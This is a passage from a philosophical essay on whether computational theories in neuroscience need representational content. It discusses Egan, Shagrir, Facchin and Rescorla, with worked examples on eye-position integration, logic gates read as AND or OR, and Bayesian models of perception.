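Shagrir accepts that the theory has a mathematical core. He asks why integration, rather than, say, exponentiation, should move the eyes to the right place. A full account of the wiring would explain how the circuit turns its input into its output, but not why that output is useful. He answers that an eye's position is the integral of its velocity. The table of the 10-degree glance describes the movement of an eye, and with suitable units it could also describe the signals in the circuit. The function the circuit computes mirrors a relation that holds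 outside it, between the eye's velocity and its position.

Shagrir builds this match into his definition of computing. On his account, a physical system computes if its inputs and outputs mirror a relation in some target domain, it implements a formal procedure with the same mathematical function, and its inputs and outputs represent the things related in that domain. The integrator represents eye velocities and positions, not numbers.

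*The Brain as an Input–Output Model of the World* (2018) argues that the match also helps scientists make discoveries. Robinson knew that some cells varied with velocity and others with position. To infer from this that the brain integrates, one must also assume that what happens between the cells mirrors what happens in the eye. Navigation researchers reason in the same way. The organs of balance respond to angular acceleration, and an animal needs to know which way it is facing, so they conclude that its brain integrates twice, first from acceleration to velocity and then from velocity to angle.

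Mirroring is less convincing for the parietal cells. If the eyes point 10 degrees to the right and a target is 5 degrees further right, the target is 15 degrees to the right of where the head points. The relation in the world is addition, but the cells multiply. Shagrir follows the philosopher Rick Grush in finding a matching product in the world, but that product depends on which eye position and which spot on the retina each cell responds to most strongly. It is more natural to say that the whole network mirrors the addition but its middle units do not. Shagrir also grants that in this case researchers discovered the multiplication by training a network and noticed the match afterwards.

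### Can the match be stated without representation?

Robinson's successful prediction shows that the match is more than an aid to readers, because researchers used it as a working premise that led them to a part of the brain. If Egan's theory proper could not include the match, her theory would be incomplete.

Shagrir's criticism in his book is that the mathematics and the intentional description together still leave out *why* the function suits the task. But Egan's theory proper also includes the ecological component. Suppose that the circuit's input u is proportional to the eye's velocity v, so that u = cv for some constant c. If the circuit integrates, and the eye started at position E₀ and is now at E, its output is

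∫u dt = c∫v dt = c(E − E₀).

The output therefore varies with eye position. This derivation explains why integration is useful and includes no claim that anything represents anything.

Shagrir's argument still improves on Egan's usual description of the ecological component. In an earlier paper, Egan says it typically consists of robust correlations between inner structures and things in the environment. Such correlations would not be enough here. The input varies with velocity, the output varies with position and the circuit integrates, but these facts look like a coincidence unless we add that position is the integral of velocity. Because that fact is about eyes, not brain states, Egan can add it to the theory without adding any cognitive content.

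Shagrir tries to show how much depends on the match by imagining a world in which the eye's velocity and position were related by exponentiation instead. In that world, the same circuit would no longer produce a code for position. He acknowledges that such a world may be impossible, and it surely is, since velocity *is* the rate at which position changes. But the signals could have related to the eye differently. If someone's eye muscles were weaker, for example, 140 spikes a second might hold the eye at 7 degrees instead of 10. Facts about how the signals relate to the eye are causal, and Egan already allows these. In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, where the dispute is over a logic gate that one can read in two ways, she likewise says that the outside facts that matter are about what causes what and not about "what represents what".

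However, the burst before a glance helps to cause the movement rather than measuring one already under way. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025) accordingly describes the integrator as turning signals for the *desired* velocity into signals for the *desired* position. If an eye muscle is paralysed, the signal may be the one for 10 degrees while the eye stays at 0. To avoid the word "desired", Egan would have to say that this signal *normally* holds the eye at 10 degrees. That is still a causal claim, but it relies on a distinction between normal and abnormal conditions, which she also needs in order to say when a reach has failed.

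Experiments on goldfish suggest where that distinction might come from. Researchers can make the fish's integrators leaky or unstable by manipulating what the fish see, and *Neuronal basis of horizontal eye velocity-to-position integration* reports that this takes about an hour. The 2025 paper suggests that visual error signals sent to the cerebellum may tune the feedback in the first place. If so, the circuit matches the eye because mismatches alter the circuit, and the match does not depend on anyone's explanatory purposes, on either a realist's account or Egan's. A realist such as Shea would see the tuning as a process that has stabilised success, and so as part of what gives the signal its content. Egan could describe it as a causal loop in which the image slips across the retina and the connections change until the slipping stops.

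### A shared structure is not yet a content

The integrator seems to satisfy a common definition of structural representation. Artiga (2026) describes such a representation, roughly, as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between a set of vehicles and a target domain to accomplish a task. The integrator's vehicles are its resting states along the line. The distances between these states correspond to distances between eye positions, and the motor neurons use the network's current state to hold the eye in place.

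The line of states also corresponds to other things, such as temperatures and share prices, just as Galileo's triangle fits earnings as well as distances. Shagrir accepts that the correspondence alone cannot settle what the states represent, so his definition lists representing and mirroring as separate conditions. He takes no position on what makes a state represent something, and he allows that the contents of a laptop's states may depend on its users. His argument about the integrator therefore shows that the theory needs the correspondence, but not that it needs the content.

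The line of states is connected with eyes and not with share prices because the circuit receives signals that vary with eye movement and sends its output to the eye muscles. Egan agrees that use is crucial, and she can describe this use causally. Her description can also be more exact than the phrase "represents eye position", which omits differences between neurons. Okamura and colleagues cite a study of goldfish in which the activity of 59 per cent of the integrator's neurons varied with the position of both eyes, 37 per cent with that of the eye on the same side, and 4 per cent with that of the opposite eye.

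Shagrir has another reason for keeping representation in the explanation. He describes what needs explaining as how representations of position are produced from representations of velocity. Any explanation of that must mention representation, as must any answer to Peacocke's question about how a creature comes to be in states with content. But neuroscientists can instead ask why the eyes stay on the clock, which is a question about where the eyes point.

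The leak is a greater difficulty for Egan. A real integrator gives less weight to older inputs, so its output is not the exact integral of its input. "Leaky integration" is also a well-understood function, and it describes what the circuit does more accurately. Yet neuroscientists usually say that the circuit integrates and treat the leak as an imperfection, apparently because the exact integral would hold the eyes still. Egan could insist that the circuit computes the leaky function and use the ecological component to explain why that function is good enough. Otherwise she has to accept that the choice of function depends partly on the task, even though she presents the mathematical description as neutral about the mechanism's surroundings.

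## Whether mathematical content is real content, and what fixes it

In the model of reaching, a brain state stands for the vector (20, 15). On Egan's view, the state's cognitive content (a movement of the hand 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward) belongs to the gloss, while its mathematical content (the pair of numbers) belongs to the theory. But if nothing in the brain makes the state about a hand, it is hard to see what could make it about two numbers.

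### What Egan has written about vectors

In 2014, Egan wrote that computational theories treat inner structures as representations of mathematical objects, and that these structures "have their mathematical contents essentially". She meant only that the theory describes a mechanism as computing a function. She advised against concluding that brain states *really* represent mathematical objects instead of cups and hands. Even mathematical content has "a pragmatic rationale", she wrote, because theorists choose from functions they already understand.

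In the précis of her 2025 book, Egan sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". She says theorists map physical states to numbers because this describes a mechanism's causal organization compactly and clearly. She also says that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none, and she makes no exception for mathematical content.

Most of the later view, including the pragmatic rationale, was already present in 2014. Even dropping the word "essentially" may only be a change of wording, because what counts as essential depends on how we sort things. The number 16 counts as essential to one of an adder's states if we sort the states by the function they help to compute, but not if we sort them by causal role.

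Egan's emphasis has changed, though. In 2014 the mathematical description distinguished one mechanism from another, whereas in the précis the causal organization comes first and the mathematics is a good way of describing it. She had earlier defended the intentional gloss in similar terms, as a clear way of showing that a theory explains what it set out to explain. If both kinds of content are there to make something easier to grasp, she needs another reason for putting mathematical content in the theory and cognitive content outside it.

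### Jackson plus Harrison equals Lincoln

Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that Egan can't give a satisfactory account of mathematical content. He applies to it the standards she uses to criticize other theories of content. An account of representation should allow for error, assign determinate contents, fit scientific practice and avoid finding representations everywhere. It should also be *natural*, explaining content without relying on meaning or on anyone's purposes. Egan can excuse cognitive content from this last requirement because she keeps it out of the theory proper, but she can't excuse mathematical content, which is part of it. Facchin concludes that mathematical content is either natural but indeterminate, or not natural, in which case the theory proper contains something non-natural.

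Egan's remarks suggest accepting that mathematical content is not natural. She thought it unlikely that any causal or evolutionary relation would connect a brain state with just one mathematical object, and she denied that computational theories need such a relation to be legitimate. But Facchin also finds a more modest account in her work, close to Cummins's account of adding machines. On this account, a state represents a number because there is a mapping under which the system computes the function. The account is natural, since the mapping exists whether or not anybody uses it, but it faces the difficulty that many other mappings exist too.

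Facchin imagines a device that takes two numbers from 1 to 9 and adds them. Given 7 and 9, it produces 16. Its states also fit a function on presidents of the United States, which takes Jackson (the seventh) and Harrison (the ninth) to Lincoln (the sixteenth). The causal processes inside the device are the same on either reading, so they don't show that its states represent numbers rather than presidents.

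In her book, Egan dismisses cases like this because the deviant readings explain nothing. In a passage that Shagrir quotes, she says that mathematical content serves to describe the causes at work when a system exercises the ability that the theory explains. This seems a fair response to the presidential reading. The only way to work out the "sum" of Jackson and Harrison is to number the presidents, add, and look up the answer, so we learn nothing from the presidential reading that we don't learn from addition.

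Other readings are harder to dismiss. Suppose the states for 7, 9 and 16 stand instead for 2⁷ (128), 2⁹ (512) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). Since 128 × 512 = 65,536, on this reading the device multiplies. Multiplication is as well understood as addition, and engineers relied on this kind of reading for centuries when they multiplied by adding lengths on a slide rule. Egan can exclude the presidents by insisting on a function from the toolbox, but more than one function in the toolbox fits. The restriction also concerns what people understand, so it doesn't make the content natural in Facchin's sense.

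### One gate and two truth tables

Facchin's other case is a logic gate, a small circuit whose inputs and outputs each have two possible values. The gate outputs a low voltage if both inputs are low, and a high voltage otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
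| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high counts as true, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the gate computes OR. If low counts as true, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND. Engineers could use it for either purpose. *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019) treats such ambiguity as pervasive in physical computers.

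Facchin adds an inverter to test whether the surrounding circuit could settle the matter. The inverter is a second gate that takes the first gate's output as its input and turns high into low and low into high.

| Inputs | First gate | Final output | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | low | true, true → false | false, false → true |
| high, low | high | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
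| low, high | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| low, low | low | high | false, false → true | true, true → false |

With high as true, the pair of gates computes NOR, which is true only when neither input is. With low as true, it computes NAND, which is true unless both inputs are. The choice remains open, and more gates will not close it. If a circuit computes a function f on one reading, then on the other reading it computes

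f*(x, y) = NOT f(NOT x, NOT y),

and the same goes for circuits with any number of inputs.

The inverter computes negation whether high voltage means true or false, so its function is settled, assuming we already know it is a logic gate. But nothing about the inverter itself determines which of the two high voltage means. Facchin concludes that even a successful account of which function a circuit computes might leave the contents of its states undetermined.

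He also asks whether a better account of physical computation would help, and finds a problem with each main kind. Some accounts say that a system must already represent something to compute, so they presuppose the content that Egan needs to explain. Others require only that a system's states correspond to the values of a function, which makes computation too easy to find. If someone groups all the states of a rock into a single state x, the rock computes F(x) = x and so represents x. *Mechanistic* accounts exclude the rock by requiring a mechanism whose job is to compute, but they still leave the gate with two readings. It doesn't help to say that the gate's being an OR gate is a basic, unexplained fact, because an engineer could still use it as an AND gate and the supposed fact would make no difference.

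Egan could say that nobody needs a computational description of the rock, since the rock has no capacity that such a description would explain. Facchin doubts that a restriction to the systems cognitive scientists study would exclude enough, because they now study plants, bacteria and even certain materials. Egan can use a narrower restriction, to systems where computing the function explains something the system does. But then the attribution of mathematical content depends on what people want to explain.

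Facchin's charge of circularity is easier to answer. He thinks Egan makes computing depend on representing numbers, while the mapping account makes representing numbers depend on computing. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, recommends the second order of explanation. But Egan doesn't have to choose between them, because she says that describing something as computing a function "just is" construing its inputs and outputs as representing arguments and values. On that view, these are two descriptions of the same fact, which is that there is a mapping that the device's causal processes conform to.

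### The same gate in two robot arms

Shagrir argues that the choice between a gate's two readings sometimes affects an explanation. If it never did, Egan could perhaps accept that the gate has both. He imagines a robot arm with a touch sensor on each side of its grasping surface, both connected to a gate like the one in the first table. Contact produces a high voltage, and a high output from the gate moves the arm. He then imagines a second robot with the same gate but different connections. We can suppose that in this robot, contact produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm.

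| Contact | First robot: voltages | Does the arm move? | Second robot: voltages | Does the arm move? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither side | low, low → low | no | high, high → high | no |
| left only | high, low → high | yes | low, high → high | no |
| right only | low, high → high | yes | high, low → high | no |
| both sides | high, high → high | yes | low, low → low | yes |

We naturally explain the first arm's behaviour by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes AND. Swapping the explanations would seem to get both arms wrong. Neither function is deviant, so Egan can't dismiss one of them as she dismissed the presidents. Since the gate is the same in both robots, something outside it has to determine which function it computes in each.

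Shagrir's own view, which he calls the *semantic* view of computation, is that cognitive content determines which function the gate computes. In the first robot, high voltages represent pressure on the arm, and in the second, low voltages do. These contents determine which voltage counts as true, and therefore the function. If he is right, Egan has a serious problem, because she says cognitive content belongs to the gloss. The function would then depend on the gloss, and the supposedly realist part of her theory would be partly a matter of purpose.

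Egan replies that the outside facts that matter are causal facts about how the voltages at the sensors affect the arm, and that we can state them without saying what any voltage represents. Someone could call the voltages representations of pressure, but that would be a gloss on the causal facts. She concludes that once we specify how the gate behaves at different voltages, its computational description is fully determinate.

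She is right that the causal facts explain both arms, but her conclusion doesn't follow. The gate responds to each pair of voltages in the same way in both robots, and its responses fit OR and AND equally well. To prefer OR for the first robot, we have to look at the sensors and motor as well as the gate.

Even looking at the whole robot leaves a choice between "OR" and "AND". The first arm moves exactly when something touches the left side *or* the right side, which is the same as saying that it stays still exactly when the left side is clear *and* the right side is clear. "OR" sounds correct because Shagrir asks why the arm moves. Someone who asked why it stays still would have just as good a reason to say "AND".

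This affects Shagrir's solution too. In the first robot, high represents contact on one side and low represents no contact. These contents determine which voltage goes with contact, but not whether contact goes with "true". Contact goes with "true" if the question is whether something is touching the arm, and with "false" if the question is whether that side is clear. Adding the contents therefore still leaves the choice between OR and AND open, so the example doesn't establish that computation depends on cognitive content. It does suggest that the choice depends partly on what someone is asking.

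### Functions, voltages and structure

Shagrir notes that some philosophers accept that outside facts fix the computation but appeal to function rather than content. Suppose engineers designed the first arm to pull away from anything it touches, and the second to close on an object once it has contact on both sides. The gate then has a different job in each arm. Something can have a job without representing anything, as a heart does in pumping blood.

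Facts of this kind are most useful for deciding how to group physical states, which is a separate problem from deciding which voltage to call true. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses an older example of Shagrir's in which a circuit distinguishes three ranges of voltage. If both inputs are high (5 to 10 volts), the output is high. If both are low (below 2.5 volts), it is low. Otherwise it is in the middle range. If high counts as true, the circuit computes AND when we group the middle range with the low one, and OR when we group it with the high one. We might use the circuit's job to decide which grouping matters, but we might also use a plainer causal fact, such as whether the motor it drives starts at 2.5 volts or at 5. Egan can therefore defend her realism about vehicles here without mentioning functions or contents.

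But functions don't settle which voltage counts as true. Moving the arm at any touch is the same job as keeping it still when both sides are clear. In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo identifies a further problem in mechanistic accounts. Computational descriptions ignore what a device is made of, but biological functions depend on the physical properties of the parts. This suggests that nothing may have the function of computing as such. Egan would also have to give up the claim that Marr's filter computes the same function in an eye, an ear or a vat, because the filter would have a different job in each, or none.

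Dewhurst leaves both content and logic out of the description of a computing mechanism. He compares a gate that gives a high output only when both inputs are high with one that gives a low output only when both are low. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine. But given one high and one low input, the first gives a low output and the second a high one. Dewhurst thinks this difference in physical behaviour is enough to tell the mechanisms apart, and that we may then assign whatever truth values we like.

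Dewhurst acknowledges that his proposal has drawbacks. Whether a circuit computes AND or OR is no longer a fact about the computation itself. A circuit that distinguishes three voltage ranges and one that distinguishes two may both serve as adders, yet his proposal implies that they compute differently. At the extreme, it implies that no two physical systems compute the same thing, because no two are physically alike in every respect. He suggests relying on experts to say that voltage matters and temperature doesn't, but admits that he is unsure how best to respond. Gualtiero Piccinini, whose mechanistic account Dewhurst builds on, departs less from tradition. As Dewhurst reports, Piccinini allows that Shagrir's circuit implements several computations, and that the context determines which one explains most.

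Dewhurst's proposal is a bigger problem for Egan's account than for his own. She values mathematical descriptions because they group together things made of very different materials, such as a mariner's calculation and activity in the premotor cortex. Describing them in terms of voltages or firing rates would separate them again. Shagrir adds that if a computational theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, mathematical content is as much a gloss as cognitive content.

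We can keep the generality without the labels. Two systems are *isomorphic* if relabelling the elements of one turns it into the other. OR becomes AND when we exchange true and false, so they have the same structure. Each has two values, and one of them is the output whenever it is among the inputs. That value is true in OR and false in AND. In Shagrir's gate it is high, which is a definite fact about the gate and holds in both robots. Shagrir lists Colin Klein among the philosophers who keep the interpretation of vehicles out of computational theories, and the title of Klein's forthcoming paper, *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*, suggests a similar answer.

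A structure of this kind is more abstract than a list of voltages, so neurons and wires can share it. It also preserves Dewhurst's comparison. A gate that outputs the higher of its two input voltages and a gate that outputs the lower are isomorphic on their own, but in a circuit that contains both, no relabelling makes them alike. But we can no longer say that the adding device computes addition *rather than* multiplication of powers of two. Some people will find this hard to accept, though a slide rule works because addition and multiplication share a structure.

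Labels can then be treated like units of measurement. Curtis-Trudel argues that a physical system has a unique computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and that a system implementing several computations at once does so relative to different schemes. Similarly, a pinch of salt weighs 7 in grams and 7,000 in milligrams. Shagrir suspects that views which appeal to an explanatory perspective are not realist enough for Egan. But a logic gate has a definite structure whichever voltage we call true, just as the salt has a definite mass whichever unit we choose. Egan already compares mathematical interpretation with measurement, so she could accept this kind of relativity more easily than Shagrir expects.

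### How much of the contrast survives

On this view, the vector that a state "represents" marks the state's place in a structure. The state is not about the vector, any more than the salt is about the number 7. The theory proper then contains nothing non-natural, because it attributes a causal structure to the brain, and the numbers belong to our description of that structure. This deals with Facchin's dilemma and gives Egan an answer to the charge in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that she confuses the computational model with the system it describes. But she can no longer say that mathematical content belongs to the theory *as content*. The assignment of particular numbers is a gloss too, at least in the sense that it depends partly on what people find useful.

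A real difference between the two kinds of content remains, and it shows up when something goes wrong. Suppose that the adding device breaks down and gives 15 for 7 and 9. On the presidential reading it has produced Buchanan instead of Lincoln. On the multiplicative reading it has produced 32,768 instead of 65,536. It has made a mistake on all three readings, because relabelling the states relabels the right answers along with them. Facchin infers from the indeterminacy of mathematical contents that they can't misrepresent, but in this case we can identify the error without settling the content. (We do have to know what the device was supposed to do, which is a separate problem.)

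Cognitive contents behave differently. As the frog and the black pellet showed, changing the cognitive content can change which states count as errors.

We can also convert one mathematical reading into another by a rule that holds everywhere, such as exchanging true and false or raising 2 to a power. No such rule leads from "small dark moving thing" to "food", because that step depends on what flies around in the frog's pond. This gives Egan the reason she needed to treat the two kinds of content differently. The structure that all the mathematical readings share belongs to the mechanism alone, so a theorist can describe it without knowing anything about the surroundings.

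The remaining contrast is therefore between causal structure and labelling of any kind, rather than between two kinds of content. This brings Egan closer to Chomsky, whom she criticized for overlooking mathematical content. If mathematical objects only label positions in a structure, Chomsky could accept them as convenient notation and still claim that the structures are not about anything.

But relabelling doesn't account for every choice theorists make. No fixed relabelling turns the leaky integral of the eye-control circuit into an exact one, because a signal that fades has a different structure from one that stays constant. If neuroscientists choose between the two descriptions with the task in mind, their interests affect the structure they attribute to the circuit as well as the numbers they use to describe it.

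## Bayesian models of perception

The models of eye control and reaching use single values, such as one eye position or one difference vector. Bayesian models of perception assign probabilities to many possible values, so psychologists can use them to describe uncertainty as well as estimates. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, Rescorla argues that these models need cognitive content. On his view, psychologists can't even identify the inner states in the models without saying what those states represent.

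### Why a shaded disc looks like a bump

A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. *Where is the light?* notes that what people see in such an image depends only on the assumed direction of the light. People normally see a bump, which psychologists have long explained by saying that the visual system assumes light comes from above.

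A Bayesian model makes the explanation more exact. The *prior* is the probability of each hypothesis before the image arrives. Suppose the prior for light from above is 0.9, and bumps and dents are equally probable. The *likelihood* is the probability of the image if a hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis given the image. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

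| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bump, light from above | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| bump, light from below | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dent, light from above | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dent, light from below | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives posteriors that add up to 1. A bump is nine times as probable as a dent, and the person sees a bump.

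These probabilities are *credences*, or degrees of confidence, and they need not match how often things happen. Someone whose only lamp stands on the floor could still have a prior of 0.9 for light from above, and would then tend to mistake dents for bumps.

### Combining sight and touch

The same mathematics applies when two senses disagree. Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it between finger and thumb. It looks 10 cm wide but feels 12 cm wide. Sight is more reliable here. Its estimates have a variance of 1, while those of touch have a variance of 4, where variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across repeated judgments of the same block.

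Suppose that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and that no width is more probable than another beforehand. The most probable width is then an average that weights each sense by 1 divided by its variance:

weight of sight = (1/1) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

weight of touch = (1/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

combined estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 cm

variance = 1 ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

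The combined estimate is more reliable than sight alone. An unweighted average of the two widths would have a variance of 1.25, so the person would do better to ignore touch than to average the two.

A prior acts like another measurement. If the person expects blocks to be about 8 cm wide, with a variance of 3.2, the estimate falls to 9.92 cm and its variance to 0.64.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine sight and touch this way. Four people judged the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw it as a pattern of dots in depth and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. The experimenters could make sight less reliable by scattering the dots.

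They first tested each sense alone to find how much taller a second ridge had to be for people to pick it as the taller one 84 per cent of the time. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5 per cent of the ridge's height. For sight, it rose from 4 per cent when the dots had no scatter to 20 per cent when they had the most. The thresholds are proportional to the spread of each sense's estimates, so their squares can be used in place of the variances to calculate the weights. Sight should therefore have a weight of about 0.82 with no scatter and about 0.15 with the most.

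People then saw and felt ridges at the same time, for one second each. For some ridges, the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. The experimenters measured how tall an ordinary ridge had to be to seem as tall as one of these. For example, if a ridge looked 58 mm tall, felt 52 mm tall and seemed as tall as an ordinary 57 mm ridge, sight had a weight of (57 − 52) ÷ (58 − 52), or about 0.83.

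The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. People also discriminated heights more finely with both senses than with either alone, by about the predicted amount. None of them noticed that the two senses were sometimes given different heights. The amount of scatter changed at random between trials and nobody received feedback, so the weights must have adjusted to each ridge within the second it was presented.

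This is good evidence that the brain takes reliability into account, at least for four people judging one property. The rule that Ernst and Banks tested treats all heights as equally probable beforehand, so their result isn't evidence for a prior.

### Retraining the assumption about light

Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) studied a prior directly in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*. People explored a scene by touch as well as sight, and what they felt indicated that the light came from an unusual direction. For example, something that looked like a bump might feel like a dent. The experience changed how they saw shape from shading, as one would expect if the prior had moved towards the new direction.

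In the table, lowering the prior for light from above from 0.9 to 0.3 also lowers the posterior for a bump to 0.3, so the same disc now looks like a dent. (Realistic models use a continuous range of directions instead of two.)

According to Rescorla, the change also carried over to a task that people had not practised, judging how light or dark surfaces looked. This result is the most informative because, if people had only learned that certain discs feel hollow, their judgements of lightness should have stayed the same. But judging lightness, like judging shape, depends on the direction of the light, since a grey surface facing a lamp may send as much light to the eye as a white one facing away from it. A single change in the prior on light direction would therefore explain both effects.

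### What Rescorla thinks the mathematics leaves out

Psychologists often use Bayesian models to explain illusions. Rescorla points out that an illusion is an inaccurate perception, so psychologists who study illusions already treat perceptions as having conditions for accuracy.

One of his main examples is a model by Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson, which explains why a faint moving pattern seems slower than a vivid one. The model's prior favours slow speeds. To use invented numbers, suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and a pattern moves at 10 degrees per second. The eye's measurement might have a variance of 1 if the pattern is vivid, which gives an estimate of 8, and a variance of 4 if it is faint, which gives an estimate of 5.

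Mathematically, the prior is a curve that falls as speed increases. The same curve could describe a prior favouring small sizes or short distances. Rescorla holds that it is a prior for slow speeds because its hypotheses are *about* speeds. If psychologists kept only the curve, they could no longer state the generalization that people underestimate the speed of faint patterns because their visual systems favour slow speeds. Like Peacocke, he thinks an explanation that leaves out content fails to explain what psychologists set out to explain.

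Rescorla also argues that the curve changes if psychologists measure speed in feet per second instead of metres per second, but the prior in someone's brain does not. He concludes that the numbers reflect our conventions and that the explanation depends on the represented speeds. If we learn only that a walker's navigation system estimates her speed as 5, we can't explain where she stops until we know whether that means metres or feet per second.

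In 2020 Egan replied to an earlier version of Rescorla's argument, comparing it to thinking that anyone who says a device adds must also say that it represents numbers in base 10. Rescorla answers that he accepts that the brain approximates Bayesian inference, and that he was objecting to treating the curves as psychologically real. The clarification is fair, but his argument still overlooks a possibility.

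In millimetres, the two estimates of the block's width are 100 and 120, with variances of 100 and 400. The combined estimate is 104, with a variance of 80. These numbers have all changed, but the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2 because they describe how the brain's states combine, whatever the units. As with the logic gate, a theorist can change the labels without changing the structure. Rescorla shows that particular numbers are not part of the brain's workings, but it doesn't follow that only represented widths or speeds are explanatory.

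A deflationist still has to explain what connects the structure with widths rather than speeds. On Egan's approach, the model defines probabilities over the values of a variable, and the ecological component connects that variable with the world. One state depends on the block's width through light, another through the fingers, and the combined state controls the grip. The walker's units also depend on calibration. The state that a theorist labels 5 might normally occur when the walker is moving at 5 metres per second.

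### Restating "the prior on light direction shifted"

Priors are harder to connect with the world this way, because they persist whether or not what they are supposed to be about is present. The prior for light from above remains in the dark and when a lamp on the floor lights the scene. It also assigns some probability to light from below, which a person may rarely encounter. So Egan can't identify this prior as a state that normally occurs when light comes from above.

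She could instead describe the prior for light from above as a *setting*. A rifle's sight is set for 200 metres if shots hit the target at that distance. We don't have to say that the sight represents a distance. Similarly, a visual system is set for light from above if that is the lighting under which it most reliably responds to shading with the states that bumps and dents normally cause.

On this description, Adams and her colleagues found that touching the scene changed a lasting state of the visual system, so that the system worked best under light from a different direction than before. The description mentions light only as part of the surroundings.

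The restatement also covers the effect on lightness. If one setting affects how the brain processes both shape and lightness, altering it should change both. If the brain has a separate setting for each, why they changed together still needs explaining. Talk of "the prior" can obscure whether there is one setting or two, since a realist might describe two separate states as containing the same assumption about light.

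A Bayesian model can also capture the strength of the prior. If the prior probability that light comes from above is 0.9, a further cue (such as a cast shadow) would have to favour light from below by more than nine to one before the disc looked like a dent. A theorist can therefore measure the strength of a prior by how much contrary evidence it takes to change what a person sees. This definition doesn't mention how the brain stores the prior, so it covers people whose brains store it differently.

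The restatement loses some precision because it doesn't determine whether the setting concerns light or shadows. A system that works best when light comes from above also works best when shadows fall below the things that cast them. A realist wants to say that the prior is about light, but if light and shadow always go together in this way, whether it is about light or shadows makes no difference to what anyone will see.

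"Works best" concedes more, because it introduces a standard of success. Egan needed a similar standard to explain how a goldfish's eye-control circuit gets tuned. Here touch can supply the standard, since someone who reaches for an expected bump and feels a dent has to adjust. As with the goldfish, Shea could say that the tuning helps give the state its content, and the restatement does not refute him.

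The restatement answers Rescorla's claim that without representation we would have no way to identify the states in a Bayesian model. The psychologists' generalization can still be stated, though in a longer and more awkward form. Rescorla also follows most Bayesian theorists in treating credence as a primitive notion, so he doesn't say what it takes for a brain to assign a probability to a hypothesis. It is therefore hard to find a fact about the brain that his description includes and the restatement omits.

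### Does the brain carry out the inference?

Both descriptions assume that the brain has a prior that can shift. *Instrumentalists* doubt this. They treat a Bayesian model as a useful way to predict what people will see, and say only that the brain behaves *as if* it carried out the inference. *Realists* such as Rescorla hold that a successful model gives us reason to believe in inner states that correspond at least roughly to the model's prior, likelihood and posterior.

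Rescorla counts several of his critics as instrumentalists, including Colombo and Seriès, whose *Bayes in the Brain* examines what it means to call perception Bayesian inference and the brain a Bayesian machine. Orlandi argues in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* that Bayesian approaches do not give a good solution to the problem of working back from an image to its causes. Rescorla also cites Orlandi for the complaint that the models depend on priors they don't explain, and replies that Darwin explained a great deal by natural selection without knowing how heredity worked.

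The philosopher Ned Block raises a different doubt in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (2018). If the visual system assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bump and 0.1 to a dent, one might expect experience to reflect some of that uncertainty, but the disc just looks like a bump. A realist can answer that people experience only the final estimate. Rescorla says that Bayesian inference in perception is inaccessible to introspection, so experience may be a poor guide to whether it happens.

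In 2023 Block used an experiment on pea plants to argue that evolution can produce Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian inference. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level was constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot, and when it was low, they grew more in the variable one. This is a sensible way to handle risk, since a plant that needs 4 units of food when the constant pot supplies 3 has a chance of getting enough only from the variable pot. But pea plants have no nervous system, and Block thinks we can safely assume they don't represent probabilities.

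Rescorla agrees about the plants. He points out that something can respond to real frequencies without having any degrees of confidence, and that the botanists did not offer a Bayesian model of root growth with a definite prior. In his view, the best models of perception explain many different effects and make accurate numerical predictions. He is right that the plants are a weak comparison, but they do show that behaving sensibly under uncertainty is not enough to establish that a system contains a prior.

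Rescorla's main argument for realism is that people's responses change as one would expect if their priors were changing. In one study, people walked a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their estimates moved towards the average distance for that session, even though they received no feedback after initial training. A realist can say that the prior moved towards the distances they had recently walked. Block replies that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. Rescorla answers that this is only a possibility until someone develops it into a model that explains the results equally well.

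In the walking study, a system could estimate each distance by adding 80 per cent of the new measurement to 20 per cent of the average of recent ones. Its estimates would move towards the average without any inner state that represents a probability. The Bayesian model also predicts that the average should have more influence when the measurement is less reliable.

Another study of navigation tested a prediction of this kind. People moving through a virtual scene tend to overshoot their target. One explanation is that they integrate their velocity with a leak, like the circuit that holds the eyes still, and so underestimate how far they have gone. The Bayesian explanation is that a prior for slow speeds makes them underestimate how fast they are going. When the experimenters removed some of the visual detail that indicates speed, people overshot by more. Only the Bayesian model predicted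 this, since a prior has more influence when the evidence is poor. A successful prediction like this is better evidence for the model than a good fit to known results.

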